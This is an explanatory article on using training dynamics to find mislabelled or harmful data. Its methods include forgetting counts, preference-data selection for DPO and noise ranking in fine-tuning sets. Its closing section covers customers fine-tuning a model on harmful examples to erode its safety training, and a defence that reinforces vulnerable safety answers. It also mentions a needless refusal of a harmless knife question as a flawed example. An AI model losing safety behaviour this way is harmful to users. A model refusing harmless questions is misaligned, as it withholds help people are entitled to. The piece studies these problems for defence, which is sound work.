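A filter that deletes forgettable examples would remove a disproportionate number of the examples that teach a model not to rely on a shortcut. In MNLI, negation words such as "not" and "never" are another shortcut, because they are common in contradictions. About 69% of all contradictions have no negation word in the second sentence, but the share is 90% among those that the model without word order forgot or never learned. Deleting these examples would probably make the final model rely more on negation words. Accuracy on the ordinary MNLI test set would reflect little of this damage, because the shortcut mostly works there too.

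If a group makes up 0.5% of the test data, a model can lose 40 percentage points of accuracy on it while overall accuracy falls by only 0.2 points. Toneva and colleagues' result for deleting 35% of CIFAR-10 doesn't rule out such a loss. The loss isn't especially likely, though, because they deleted the least forgotten images, and networks tend to forget unusual ones.

Deleting the most suspicious examples is riskier. The network in Maini and colleagues' experiments soon forgot correctly labelled planes on green backgrounds, so a filter based on forgetting time would remove them. A network retrained without them could rely even more on the background to recognise planes. If most planes in the test set appear against the sky, average accuracy might stay the same or even rise. Engineers who know which groups matter can check for this by measuring each group's accuracy before and after filtering.

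### Deleting difficult preference data

In preference tuning, a later stage of training for many language models, deleting hard examples can help a great deal. Each example consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. A common method called direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. It measures progress by the reward gap,

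gap = β × [log(p₊ / q₊) − log(p₋ / q₋)],

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the model being trained gives to the preferred and rejected answers, q₊ and q₋ are those of the model before preference tuning, and β is a constant. A positive gap means that training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, filter examples by difficulty rather than forgetting. They define an example's learned step as the earliest training step after which its gap stays above 0.4. This resembles first-split learning time, except that they measure it on examples the model isn't training on. Checking every example after every step takes a lot of compute, so their filter uses average loss instead. They split the data in half, train a model on each half and record its loss on the other half. They repeat this twice with new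 splits and average each example's three losses. This average ranked examples much as the learned step did, with correlations of about 0.92 to 0.93.

Gao and colleagues then kept only the easiest half of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and trained on it from easy to hard. Mistral-7B's win rate against GPT-4-Turbo on a standard set of 805 prompts rose from 12.5% with ordinary DPO to 28.9%. Llama-3-8B's rose from 15.5% to 25.3%. Part of the gain may reflect the filtered models' tendency to give longer answers. When the benchmark corrects for length, Llama's improvement shrinks from 9.8 points to 6.7. They also chose the 50% cutoff after looking at results on the same 805 prompts, though with a different judge. But win rates also rose on a separate benchmark, Arena-Hard, from 10.4% to 17.0% for Mistral and from 15.9% to 24.1% for Llama, so the choice of cutoff can't account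 for the whole effect.

Gao and colleagues argue that many of the hard examples are correct but too difficult for the model. As evidence, they trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on a smaller preference dataset. The best fraction of the data to keep rose from 64% for the 3B model to 81% for the 14B model. Wrong labels alone wouldn't obviously produce this pattern, since a wrong label is wrong for a model of any size.

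It is surprising that late-learned images were worth keeping but the equivalent preference data was not. The length of training may explain the difference. Maini and colleagues trained for up to 100 epochs, which is usually enough for a network to fit hard images and benefit from them, while Gao and colleagues trained for one. A model trained on a hard example only once may not learn it, but the update still changes the weights that it uses for other prompts. If this is the reason, longer training or a larger model would make more of the hard data worth keeping. The benchmarks may also contain few prompts that the deleted examples would have helped with.

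Researchers disagree about whether to keep hard preference data. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) proposes keeping the examples with the smallest reward gaps because the model has the most to learn from them. Gao and colleagues would delete broadly the same examples.

### Alternatives to deletion

Correcting a wrong label keeps the example in the dataset, but it requires knowing the correct label. Preference data has only two possible labels for each pair, so an engineer can swap the preferred and rejected answers. But swapping every flagged pair also makes the correct labels wrong, so it reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the flagged pairs are mislabeled. At the 13% precision estimated earlier for a dataset with 1% errors, swapping would create almost seven new errors for each one it fixed.

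Gao and colleagues swapped the labels of the hardest 40% of one dataset. Performance still dropped, so they concluded that wrong labels weren't the main cause. But swapping them all would also have failed if, say, a third of those labels had been wrong. Using a separate reward model to choose which labels to swap raised Mistral's win rate only from 12.5% to 13.1%, far less than deleting the hard examples did. This is better evidence that the hard examples weren't mostly mislabelled, provided that the reward model could detect wrong labels.

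A softer option is to keep suspicious examples but give them less weight. The theory of Soudry and colleagues suggests a limit to this. With exponential loss, giving an example a tenth of its normal weight has the same effect as adding log 10, or about 2.3, to its margin:

0.1 × exp(−margin) = exp(−(margin + 2.3)).

If training continues indefinitely, the margins grow without limit and this constant stops mattering, so the model eventually fits a wrong label even if it is down-weighted. Down-weighting should therefore work best in short runs, which are common in fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues tried a related method, label smoothing, which treats every label as correct with a probability of 0.6. It hardly changed Mistral's win rate and slightly lowered Llama's. But label smoothing treats all examples alike, so the result is weak evidence about down-weighting only the suspicious ones.

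Human review is slower, but a person can often tell a wrong label from an unusual picture, which the automatic scores don't do. The 36 images that Toneva and colleagues' network forgot most often in CIFAR-100 all appear in the dataset under more than one label. For example, one picture appears once as an oak and once as a willow. Deleting both copies would lose the picture, but a reviewer who knows trees could keep the correctly labelled copy. Some cases have no clear correction. One picture is labelled both "girl" and "baby" and may fit both, so a reviewer would have to change the dataset's rules to resolve it.

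With language models, part of an answer may be worth keeping even if the rest isn't. Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting*, work with tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model produces one at a time. Their title refers to a training method, and they don't count forgetting events or use them to find bad data. They first fine-tune a copy of the model on separate data and measure how much better it then predicts each token in the main dataset. In their main experiments, the 70% of tokens with the largest improvement count as positive and the rest as negative. The model then trains to minimize

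(average loss on positive tokens) − λ × (average loss on negative tokens),

where λ rises during training from zero to about 0.25. The minus sign means that the model learns to make the negative tokens less probable.

Taheri and colleagues compared this with leaving out the negative tokens and with leaving out whole answers. The table shows average scores across five benchmarks for three sizes of Llama model.

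| Treatment of the low-scoring data | 1 billion weights | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on it as usual | 30.4 | 46.9 | 51.0 |
| Leave out whole answers | 30.9 | 46.4 | 52.2 |
| Leave out tokens | 32.4 | 48.8 | 55.1 |
| Train the model against the tokens | 34.9 | 52.2 | 59.3 |

Leaving out whole answers made little difference, and it slightly lowered the middle model's average. Leaving out tokens worked better, probably because it kept the useful parts of mixed answers. Training against the tokens worked best, although Taheri and colleagues tuned λ on the same benchmarks, which may exaggerate its advantage.

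Training against flagged data also makes false alarms more harmful. Training against a correct but rare technical term makes the model less likely to use it, whereas deleting the term only removes a chance to learn it, and the model may still know it from pretraining. When Taheri and colleagues treated 60% of the tokens as negative instead of 30%, average performance fell significantly, which they attribute to useful tokens among the negative ones.

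## How far the scores change with the seed, the model and the settings

Deleting, correcting or down-weighting a flagged example makes sense only if its score reflects the example itself, but the score also depends on the training run. It can change with the network, the optimizer, the learning rate and the random seed, a number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the mini-batches. If changing one of these puts different examples at the top of the list, the original ranking was partly a result of the run rather than of the examples.

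A score can be stable without being useful. Forgetting counts agree well between runs on CIFAR-10, but they had the lowest AUC on that dataset in the 2022 comparison.

### Repeating the run with a new seed

Toneva and colleagues counted forgetting events on CIFAR-10 with ten seeds. The average correlation between the counts from pairs of seeds was 0.892. When they split the runs into two groups of five and added up the counts in each group, the correlation between the totals was 0.976.

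The 0.976 is what one would expect from the 0.892. Suppose every count is a stable part plus noise that is independent from run to run. If single runs have a correlation of r, then sums over k runs have a correlation of

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

For r = 0.892 and k = 5, this gives 4.46 / 4.568, or 0.976. So the differences between seeds behave like random noise, which averaging reduces. Chance can't explain the high forgetting counts, since the copy trained with shuffled updates forgot no image more than twice.

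Scores can correlate well overall but still vary at the top of the ranking, which is the part a filter uses. With 100 seeds, grouped into 20 averages of five, Toneva and colleagues found a narrow confidence interval for the least forgotten images. But *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* (2024) reports that difficulty scores generally vary more between runs for harder examples, and that ranking or thresholding examples is unreliable with only a few runs.

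Maini and colleagues report a correlation between seeds of 0.81 for second-split forgetting time and 0.52 for learning time. (Their appendix gives 0.83 and 0.56.) By the formula above, an engineer would have to average learning times over about four runs to match the stability of one forgetting time. But learning time needs only one stage of training and forgetting time needs two, so it takes about half as much training, not a quarter, to reach the same stability with forgetting time.

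### Pretrained models

These networks all started from random weights, whereas fine-tuning starts from a trained model. In *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, Daga and Ramu (2026) repeated the seed test on two pretrained image models, ResNet-18 and DeiT-Small. DeiT-Small is a transformer, like most language models. They fine-tuned each model on about 1,400 retinal scans and on 5,094 photographs of 200 bird species, with ten seeds and up to 50 epochs. The table gives the average rank correlation between seeds for three scores. Retention is the share of epochs in which the model gets an example right, counted after the first epoch in which it does.

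| Data and model | Forgetting count | Retention | First correct epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans, ResNet-18 | 0.385 | 0.475 | 0.412 |
| Retinal scans, DeiT-Small | 0.561 | 0.603 | 0.716 |
| Birds, ResNet-18 | 0.367 | 0.471 | 0.519 |
| Birds, DeiT-Small | 0.367 | 0.387 | 0.562 |

The forgetting count was much less stable here than on CIFAR-10, and less stable than retention in every row. If the averaging formula also holds roughly for rank correlations, an engineer would need to average the counts over 7 to 15 fine-tuning runs to match the correlation of 0.892 found between two individual runs in 2018.

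One likely reason is that pretrained models forget little, so most examples tie at zero. Once it had learned them, ResNet-18 never forgot roughly 55% of the examples, and DeiT-Small roughly 76%. The effect can be stronger with text. *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) counted forgetting events on CoNLL03, a dataset for recognising names in news articles. An older type of network forgot 71% of the examples at least once, BERT without pretraining 9.9%, and pretrained BERT only 3.0%. If 5% of such a dataset were mislabelled, at least two in five errors would have a count of zero, even if every example that pretrained BERT forgot was mislabelled.

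In an earlier version of their study, Daga and Ramu concluded that forgetting was not reproducible, with correlations between 0.002 and 0.137. The correlations were this low because of a programming error. Changing the seed also changed which images were in the training set, but the code matched images by their position in the list, so it mostly compared different images. Matching them by file name raised the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.53. The error did not cause a crash or produce any numbers that looked impossible. As a safeguard, they suggest using the same code to correlate a run with itself, which should give exactly 1.

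Daga and Ramu updated all the weights of their models. Many engineers instead use low-rank adapters, which freeze the original weights and train a small set of added ones. This changes how an update on one example affects the others, so the figures above may not apply to training with adapters.

### Changing the network, and using a small one as a proxy

An engineer could save a lot of computation by scoring the data with a small network and then training a large one on the filtered data. Toneva and colleagues found that largely the same CIFAR-10 images were unforgettable for ResNet18 and for a simple network with two convolutional layers. They also used ResNet18's ranking to choose data for WideResNet, a larger network, which performed nearly as well when trained without the 30% of images that ResNet18 forgot least. ResNet18 took two hours to train and WideResNet eight, so ranking the images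 with ResNet18 saved up to six hours.

Both tests concern the easy images, though, such as a plane against a clear sky. Two networks can give those images similar scores and still differ on which hard images look mislabelled.

Maini and colleagues compared forgetting times from ResNet-9 and the much deeper ResNet-50 and found a correlation of 0.63 overall and 0.85 among the top-ranked examples. Restricting a correlation to a narrow part of a ranking usually lowers it, so the 0.85 is encouraging for anyone who only wants the most suspicious examples. However, both networks belong to the same family, so the comparison doesn't show whether the scores would agree across different families.

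Scores agree less between model families than within them. On the retinal scans, Daga and Ramu found rank correlations of 0.45 between two ResNet-18 runs and 0.59 between two DeiT-Small runs, but only 0.30 between the two models. On the bird images, the correlations were 0.44, 0.37 and 0.19. These figures are for the decay constant, a fitted rate of forgetting that mainly separates examples the model forgot from those it didn't. The tenth of examples that each model forgot fastest overlapped by about 45% on the scans and 25% on the birds, compared with 10% by chance. DeiT-Small usually stopped training earlier, so it had less time to forget examples, but the gap in agreement remained when Daga and Ramu cut all runs to the same length.

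Language models also differ in how many examples they forget. *Less Learn Shortcut* (2022) reports that, when fine-tuned on SNLI, a large dataset of sentence pairs, BERT forgot 55,696 examples and RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, forgot 37,466. Such differences are systematic enough that *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* could reliably tell types of model apart by their scores on as few as eight examples.

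Whether a proxy has to agree with the final model depends on what the proxy is for. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues wanted examples that contradict simple shortcuts, and the examples forgotten by two simple models helped BERT more than those BERT itself forgot. Both simple models worked about equally well, probably because they had learned similar shortcuts. A weak proxy is riskier for finding errors or unsafe text, since GPT-2 Medium showed no difference in forgetting between unsafe examples and the rest. An engineer could plant a few known bad examples and check that the proxy ranks them highly before using it on the whole dataset.

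### The optimizer and the learning rate

The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the same learning rate for every weight, while Adam adjusts the step size for each weight separately. On CIFAR-10 with planted errors, Maini and colleagues found that a network trained with SGD learned the mislabelled images later than many of the good ones. With Adam, it learned a large share of both at the same time, so learning time hardly separated them, but forgetting time still did. This is an advantage for fine-tuning, where Adam is a common choice, although they show the result only in scatter plots, without an AUC for each optimizer.

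Forgetting time is sensitive to the learning rate of the second stage instead. In the theory section, each new invented chair added half of its vector to the weights. The next table shows why the learning rate matters by repeating that calculation with a much smaller and a much larger multiple. A negative margin means the model has forgotten the example.

| Multiple added per chair | Mislabelled chair, after three updates | Throne, lowest margin |
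|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.999 |
| 0.5 | −0.7 | 0.9 |
| 10 | −33 | −1 |

With very small updates, the model forgets neither example, so their forgetting times tie. With very large updates, it also forgets the correctly labelled throne, because the effect of random overlap is now large enough to flip the prediction. In a deep network, too high a learning rate can also make training diverge, and the network then forgets nearly everything.

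Maini and colleagues list peak learning rates of 0.1 and 0.01 in their appendix and compare three schedules for the second stage. One raises the rate for ten epochs and then lowers it to zero, one follows a cosine curve, and one raises it steadily for up to 100 epochs. They designed the last one to make the network eventually forget every example, which would give a finer ranking than a run that never forgets most of them. Very low rates failed under all three schedules, but high rates separated the errors well. They averaged forgetting times over five seeds before computing the AUC, so a single run would probably do somewhat worse.

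They advise using a "reasonable" learning rate, such as that of the first stage. But they cut the rate tenfold for CIFAR-100, and engineers fine-tune language models at far lower rates than either of the two they list. Without known errors, it is hard to tell whether a rate is right. One can deliberately flip a few hundred labels and choose the rate that ranks those examples highest, though this tunes the method for random errors rather than realistic ones.

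### Short runs have few forgetting events to count

Each forgetting event takes up two checks, so an example seen E times can have at most E/2 of them, rounded down. A 200-epoch run allows 100, a three-epoch run like the one Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues used for BERT allows one, and a single epoch allows none. If the model gets the example wrong the first time it sees it, the limit is (E − 1)/2, rounded down, so two epochs also allow none.

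In a three-epoch run, the forgetting count is thus a yes-or-no score. If the model forgets a share h of the bad examples and a share f of the good ones, the AUC is

AUC = 0.5 + (h − f) / 2.

With h = 40% and f = 10%, that is 0.65, and the engineer can't choose a stricter cutoff because all the forgotten examples tie. The true h may be lower. Daga and Ramu estimate that, among examples their models forgot at least once, the chance of the model forgetting one it currently gets right is 2% to 5% per epoch. At that rate, the model would forget between 4% and 10% of these examples in a three-epoch run, if it starts out getting them right.

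A run can be shorter than 200 epochs. Toneva and colleagues found that the ranking was very stable after 75 epochs, and they considered 25 enough for a good correlation with the final ranking. Some of this agreement is automatic, because the final count includes all the events from the first 75 epochs. The learning rate also fell to a fifth of its earlier value at epoch 60, which may have made later forgetting rarer.

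The table compares several ways to get a finer score from a short run of three epochs. A check involves only the model's prediction, without a weight update, so it takes roughly a third as much compute as training on the same example.

| Method | Possible scores | Approximate cost in epochs of training |
|---|---|---|
| One check per epoch, during training | 0 or 1 | 3 |
| Ten extra checks of all the data per epoch, counted alone | 0 to 15 | 13 |
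| Five seeds, counts added | 0 to 5 | 15 |
| Loss or margin, recorded during training | Continuous | 3 |

Frequent checks give the widest range of forgetting counts, but the model barely changes between checks, so many of the extra events may come from borderline examples whose predictions flip back and forth. Additional seeds provide more independent evidence. Recording the loss or the margin takes almost no extra compute, because the model already computes the necessary numbers, and it also captures partial forgetting. If the probability of the recorded label drops from 90% to 60%, the prediction and the forgetting count stay the same, but the loss rises.

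Daga and Ramu's results suggest how much a continuous score can help. They first trained only the final layer of each model for five epochs and recorded the loss on every example. This loss predicted the decay constant in a different run with a rank correlation of 0.29 to 0.43. In two of the four combinations of data and model, it was a better predictor than the decay constant from a complete fine-tuning run. But loss this early in training measures how difficult an example is, so a high loss may flag rare examples as readily as wrong ones.

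Generated answers add another source of noise, because a language model that samples its answers can give a right one and then a wrong one without any change in its weights. If it answers a question correctly half the time, and each of three checks samples one answer, it has a 50% chance of showing a forgetting event even if training has stopped. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) measured a similar effect for labels that sort training questions by difficulty. With 32 sampled answers per question, two tests of the same model disagreed about 81% as much as tests of separately trained models did. With 128 answers, the figure was about 74%, though it came from a single pair of models. An engineer can avoid this noise by always taking the model's most probable answer, or by measuring the loss on the training answer.

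### What averaging over seeds can and can't fix

Averaging scores over several runs reduces random differences. If the noise is independent between runs, averaging over k runs divides its variance by k. *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* found that averaging almost always made each type of difficulty score more consistent and made different types agree more closely, except for scores based on gradients.

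Averaging scores over several runs can't remove an error common to all of them. Suppose a network forgets a rare but correctly labelled image six times on average and a mislabelled image five times, and both counts vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2. If the noise follows a bell curve, the rare image ranks as more suspicious in about 64% of single runs. Averaging over five runs raises this to 79%, and averaging over 25 runs raises it to 96%. Averaging therefore makes the ranking more reproducible, but it also makes the rare image more likely to be deleted before the mislabelled one.

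Wrong labels in rare groups are another case, since the second half of the data contains almost nothing to correct them. New random splits can help when a group has two members, because the two land in opposite halves about half the time, but they can't help an example that is the only one of its kind.

Daga and Ramu found no relationship between the size of a class and how fast their models forgot it. The smallest class of retinal scans had 19 training images, and ResNet-18 never forgot 87.5% of them, compared with 34.2% in a class of 72. They drew images from small classes more often when training on the scans, which may have protected those classes. They made no such adjustment for the 200 bird species and found no effect of class size there either, but those species all had similar numbers of images, so the result is little evidence about very rare groups. Agreement between seeds can't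 reveal a consistent bias, so an engineer looking for one has to compare the share of examples flagged in each known group.

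## Observations on data with no planted errors

Engineers cleaning a dataset normally don't know which examples are wrong, so they have to inspect the ones with the highest forgetting scores to see what, if anything, is wrong with them. Researchers have done this with photographs, film reviews, company conversations and safety training data. The forgotten examples had different problems in each dataset, and some had none.

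### Ambiguous photographs and contradictory film reviews

In unaltered CIFAR-10, Toneva and colleagues compared the images their network forgot most often with those it never forgot. The unforgettable images were easy to recognise, with a centred object or the most obvious features of the class. The most forgotten were more ambiguous or unusual, such as a truck against a brown background. Toneva and colleagues suggest that these images may share too little with the rest of their class to benefit from what the network learns from the others.

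A simple calculation shows why ambiguous images can come out on top. Suppose a network gets an example right with the same probability p at every check, independently of earlier checks. Over E checks, the average number of forgetting events is

(E − 1) × p × (1 − p),

which is largest when p is one half. Over 20 checks, an image that the network gets right half the time has 4.75 forgetting events on average. A mislabelled image whose wrong label the network predicts only 10% of the time has 1.71. Real predictions aren't independent from one epoch to the next, but the tendency is probably real. The forgetting count is highest when a network can't settle on an answer, while a network that consistently rejects a wrong label has little to forget.

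Maini and colleagues looked at images sorted by learning time and forgetting time. The MNIST digits that the network learned last and forgot first were mislabelled. Digits that it learned early but forgot early seemed ambiguous, and those that it learned late but never forgot seemed atypical. The CIFAR-10 images that the network learned late but never forgot had correct labels and showed their objects in unusual ways. The forgotten CIFAR-10 images were more mixed than the forgotten digits. Maini and colleagues note that a network may forget a photograph because it is mislabelled or ambiguous, or because the network relies on a misleading feature.

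They also tested text by fine-tuning BERT on one half of SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and then on the other half. They list ten sentences from the first half that the model had forgotten by the third epoch of training on the second, and all ten have the wrong label. For example, "The bottom line is the piece works brilliantly" is labelled negative and "Lacks depth" is labelled positive.

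The wrong labels in this list were probably planted. Maini and colleagues don't say whether they had changed these labels, but they describe the experiment as a repeat of the same setup, which in their tests of mislabelled data meant changing 10% of the labels at random. The errors also look random. A tired annotator might misread a sentence that praises a film after a long complaint, but would be less likely to mark "Lacks depth" as positive. The list is therefore better evidence that second-split forgetting works on text than that it finds the mistakes people make. It also doesn't show how many wrong labels the model didn't forget.

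### Horses, planes and a misleading background

In another experiment, Maini and colleagues used only the horses and planes in CIFAR-10. They trained ResNet-9 to tell the two apart using half of the images, then continued training on the other half. The first images it forgot included correctly labeled horses against blue backgrounds and planes against green ones. Most horses stand on grass and most planes appear against the sky, so the network had apparently learned to use the background as a shortcut, which these images contradicted.

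The overlap argument from the theory section explains how this can happen. Suppose each photograph has two coordinates, one for the object's shape and one for the background, which is slightly more prominent. Horses are labeled +1 and planes −1. An ordinary horse on grass is then (1, 1.2), an ordinary plane in the sky is (−1, −1.2), and a horse against a blue background is (1, −1.2). Training on an ordinary horse adds a multiple of (1, 1.2) to the weights, and so does training on an ordinary plane, because it subtracts a multiple of (−1, −1.2). The table shows how one full addition of (1, 1.2) changes the margins of four images from the first half.

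| Image | Recorded label | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|
| Horse on grass | Horse | +2.44 |
| Horse on grass | Plane | −2.44 |
| Horse against blue | Horse | −0.44 |
| Horse against blue | Plane | +0.44 |

The network forgets the mislabelled horse on grass fastest, as desired. But it also forgets the correctly labelled horse against a blue background, and would remember the same picture if it were labelled "plane". For images whose background suggests the wrong class, a filter based on forgetting would remove correctly labelled examples and keep mislabelled ones.

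In this example the errors still come first. In practice, the exceptions may make up most of the list, because horses against blue backgrounds could easily outnumber CIFAR-10's few mislabelled horses.

The second half of the data also contains exceptions, which help the network remember those in the first half. Each horse against blue in the second half raises the margin of a similar horse by 1 + 1.44, or 2.44. If every image has the same weight, the network stops forgetting the first half's exceptions once exceptions make up more than about 15% of the second half, since 0.15 × 2.44 roughly balances 0.85 × 0.44. Deleting exceptions from the whole dataset moves their share of the second half further below that threshold.

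Maini and colleagues present the experiment as a way to diagnose a trained model, and they didn't test what happens after such a deletion. Methods exist for making a model rely less on a misleading feature, but an engineer first has to know what the feature is. Looking through the earliest-forgotten images can reveal it, and the engineer would then naturally keep those images and collect more like them. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues did something similar when they gave BERT extra training on forgettable sentence pairs.

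The evidence consists of example pictures, without a count of how many early-forgotten horses had blue backgrounds or how common blue backgrounds were among horses overall. People can easily see patterns that aren't there in a small set of pictures. A stronger test would be to shuffle the forgotten and remembered images, have reviewers describe each background without knowing the image's group, and then compare the groups.

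### Ranking fine-tuning data by how often the model gets it right

*Identifying Noise in Human-Created Datasets using Training Dynamics from Generative Models* (Hanafi, Jindal and colleagues, 2025) provides such a comparison for text. Its method, TDRanker, fine-tunes a model on the suspect data, usually for 20 epochs, and checks after each epoch whether the model's output matches the recorded answer. An example's score is the share of epochs in which it does, which is cumulative accuracy divided by the number of epochs. The examples with the lowest scores are the most suspicious. TDRanker doesn't count forgetting events, but each epoch in which the model has forgotten an example lowers its score.

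Hanafi and colleagues wanted to know whether detectors developed for encoder models, such as BERT, also work for autoregressive models, such as GPT-2. An encoder reads a whole text and turns it into numbers that a classifier can use. An autoregressive model produces text one token at a time, as chatbots do.

Before the tests on unaltered data, errors were planted in three datasets. QNLI asks whether a passage answers a question, OpenBookQA consists of multiple-choice questions, and the version of MELD used here asks whether an utterance expresses anger or surprise. In OpenBookQA, 5% of the labels were changed, and in the other two, 10%. Then 10% of each dataset, chosen at random or by one of three rankings, was checked, and any errors found were corrected. The table gives the percentage of checked examples that had wrong labels.

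| Data and model | Random | Variability of confidence | Average confidence | Average correctness (TDRanker) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI, GPT-2 | 8 | 9 | 2 | 34 |
| QNLI, BERT | 15 | 14 | 15 | 29 |
| OpenBookQA, GPT-2 | 4.4 | 6.7 | 8.5 | 11.3 |
| OpenBookQA, BERT | 5.7 | 5.9 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| MELD, GPT-2 | 8.7 | 4.8 | 14.7 | 41.6 |
| MELD, BERT | 16.5 | 16.5 | 20.4 | 48.5 |

Average correctness was far better than the alternatives on QNLI and MELD. On OpenBookQA it had a small advantage with GPT-2 and none with BERT. The random column for MELD with BERT shows 16.5% errors, which is odd because a random check of 231 examples should find about 10%, give or take 2 percentage points. The BERT figures for MELD may therefore overstate every method's performance.

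Hanafi and colleagues conclude that older detectors don't carry over directly from encoders to autoregressive models. The table supports this only weakly, because the confidence rankings did little or no better than random checking with BERT too. Their definition of confidence is a more likely explanation. They describe it as the model's confidence in its own output, whereas the scores that did well in the image experiments measure the probability of the recorded label. If a model gives 95% to the right answer and 5% to a wrong recorded label, the example looks easy by the first measure but suspicious by the second. This could explain why average confidence did worse than random checking on QNLI with GPT-2. The result therefore doesn't show that the probability of the recorded label is a poor score for language models.

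After the corrections, Hanafi and colleagues trained each model for another 20 epochs. GPT-2's accuracy on QNLI rose from 72% to 79% with TDRanker and to 73% with random checks. On OpenBookQA, it rose from 27% to 50% with TDRanker and to 47% with random checks. The random checks had corrected only 22 of 4,957 labels, so nearly all of the gain must have come from the extra training. BERT's accuracy was one to three percentage points higher with TDRanker than with random checks. On QNLI, the difference was one point, or two of the 200 test questions.

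They also repeated the cleaning step many times, checking 10% of the data each time. Ranking by correctness removed errors about twice as fast as the confidence rankings. Errors also declined when they changed 30%, 50% or 70% of the labels in QNLI, which they take as evidence that the method is robust. But any check that only corrects errors will reduce them, however the examples are chosen. Even random checks of 10% of the data would leave only about 12% of the errors after 20 rounds (0.9^20). And QNLI has two labels, so once half of them have been changed at random, the labels contain no information about which answer is right, and a falling error rate is little evidence that the ranking works.

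### Conversations from a company

Hanafi and colleagues also applied TDRanker, without planting any errors, to two sets of conversations with an AI assistant, one about cloud software and one about government services. An outside annotation company had written and labelled the conversations. One task was to decide whether a question can stand alone or depends on earlier parts of the conversation. An annotator had marked "What should I do if I smell burning insulation?" as unable to stand alone, though it clearly can. The team fine-tuned GPT-2 on the data, and one of the researchers read the examples at both ends of the ranking.

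In the government version of this task, which had 600 examples, the researcher judged 52 of the 100 lowest-ranked examples to be faulty, compared with one of the 100 highest-ranked. With at least 53 faulty examples in the set, a random sample of 100 would contain an average of about nine or more. Reading the 100 lowest-ranked examples therefore found at most about six times as many faulty ones as reading 100 at random would have. The advantage is smaller if the middle 400 also contain faulty examples. The result also depends on one person's judgement, and Hanafi and colleagues don't say whether that person knew each example's rank.

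Twenty of the faulty examples had problems only in the text, and another 13 had problems in both the text and the label. For example, "What time will it take to get a reply on an appeal?" should begin "How long will it take". Hanafi and colleagues traced many of these problems to particular annotators whose first language wasn't English.

Whether an ungrammatical question is bad training data depends on who will use the assistant. People who contact a government service also make grammatical mistakes, and the assistant has to understand them. Deleting every awkward question could make the assistant worse at serving them. Hanafi and colleagues mainly use the ranking to choose examples for human review, so a reviewer can correct a label and leave the question as it is.

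The method worked less well when the model had to generate text. In the government conversations, annotators had rewritten 300 questions to stand alone, and GPT-2 learned to do the same. A larger model, LLaMA-3-70B, judged whether each output matched the annotator's version. Hanafi and colleagues counted only the last ten of the 20 epochs, so that examples learned late wouldn't look suspicious. They focused on original questions so garbled that the meaning was lost, such as "And what conditions should maintain?". The bottom of the ranking had only 5% more of these than the top. One possible reason is that annotators often carried the mistake over into their rewritten version. A model can match such an answer by copying, even when the question makes no sense.

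This was a documented trial of the method on a company's own data, not a routine part of preparing data. The main results for the conversations cover what the ranking found, not whether a model trained on the corrected data performed better. Hanafi and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to larger models. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and 20 epochs is long for fine-tuning a language model. In a three-epoch run, the correctness score can take only four values, so many examples would tie.

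### When the forgotten answers are the ones to keep

The safety training examples that a chatbot forgets may be the ones that most need protection. In *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) consider a company that trains a language model on risky requests paired with safe answers, then lets customers fine-tune it on their own data. Some customers may include harmful examples, by accident or on purpose.

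Chen and colleagues wanted to know which of the safe answers a model loses during the customer's fine-tuning. They give each safety example a harmful score, HS(i, t), which is 1 if the model's answer is harmful at check t and 0 if it is safe. Their count is

ForgotNum(i) = the number of checks t at which HS(i, t) > HS(i, 0),

where check 0 takes place before the customer's fine-tuning begins. They describe this as the number of times an answer goes from safe to harmful, but the formula counts every check at which the answer is harmful. An answer that turns harmful at the third of eight checks and stays harmful has a count of six, although the model lost it only once. The difference hardly matters for their method, which only asks whether the count is above zero.

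In the first experiment, a model was fine-tuned to classify film reviews, with harmful examples making up 0%, 10% or 20% of the data. The model forgot roughly twice as many safe answers when the data included harmful examples as when it did not. A large share of the forgotten answers were the same in all three runs. Forgotten answers also overlapped substantially across three tasks (film reviews, mathematical word problems and news topics), each with 10% harmful data.

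Chen and colleagues measure the overlap by dividing the number of answers forgotten in all three runs by the number forgotten in the run that forgot fewest. This ratio is hard to interpret without knowing how much each run forgot. For three unrelated runs, the expected ratio is 4% if they forget 10%, 20% and 20% of the answers, but 64% if they forget 40%, 80% and 80%. A fair comparison would subtract the overlap expected by chance.

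The vulnerable answers were often of kinds underrepresented in the safety data, and small changes to the model's weights raised their loss more than that of other answers. The model forgot these answers partly because it had seen too few like them, so a filter that deleted forgotten answers as errors would make the shortage worse.

Chen and colleagues therefore train the model harder on the vulnerable answers. Since a company can't know what its customers will upload, they simulate an attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model on Alpaca with 10% harmful examples added. Any safety example that this copy forgets at least once goes into the vulnerable group. They then repeat the safety training and, at each step, choose which of the two groups to draw examples from. If q(i) is the probability of choosing group i and f(i) is a measure of how badly the model is doing on it, the rule is

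new q(i) ∝ q(i) × exp(η × f(i)),

where η sets how quickly the probabilities change. Suppose the groups start at 50% each, η is 1, and f is 1.0 for the vulnerable group and 0.4 for the other. The probability of choosing the vulnerable group then rises to about 65%. (The algorithm also corrects for how often it samples each group.)

The measure f combines the group's ordinary loss with its loss after a small change to the weights in the direction that most increases that loss. The second part counts for more as training proceeds. A low f therefore means the model gives safe answers and would probably still do so after some further fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues report that, on four fine-tuning tasks, the method made models less harmful than competing methods did, without making them worse at the tasks.

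The method depends on the quality of the safety data. Suppose that data includes a refusal to answer a harmless question about kitchen knives. Training on a customer's helpful, harmless data would tend to make the model forget the refusal, so the method would put that example in the vulnerable group and train on it more. But the refusal is a mistake, and reinforcing it would make the chatbot needlessly unhelpful.

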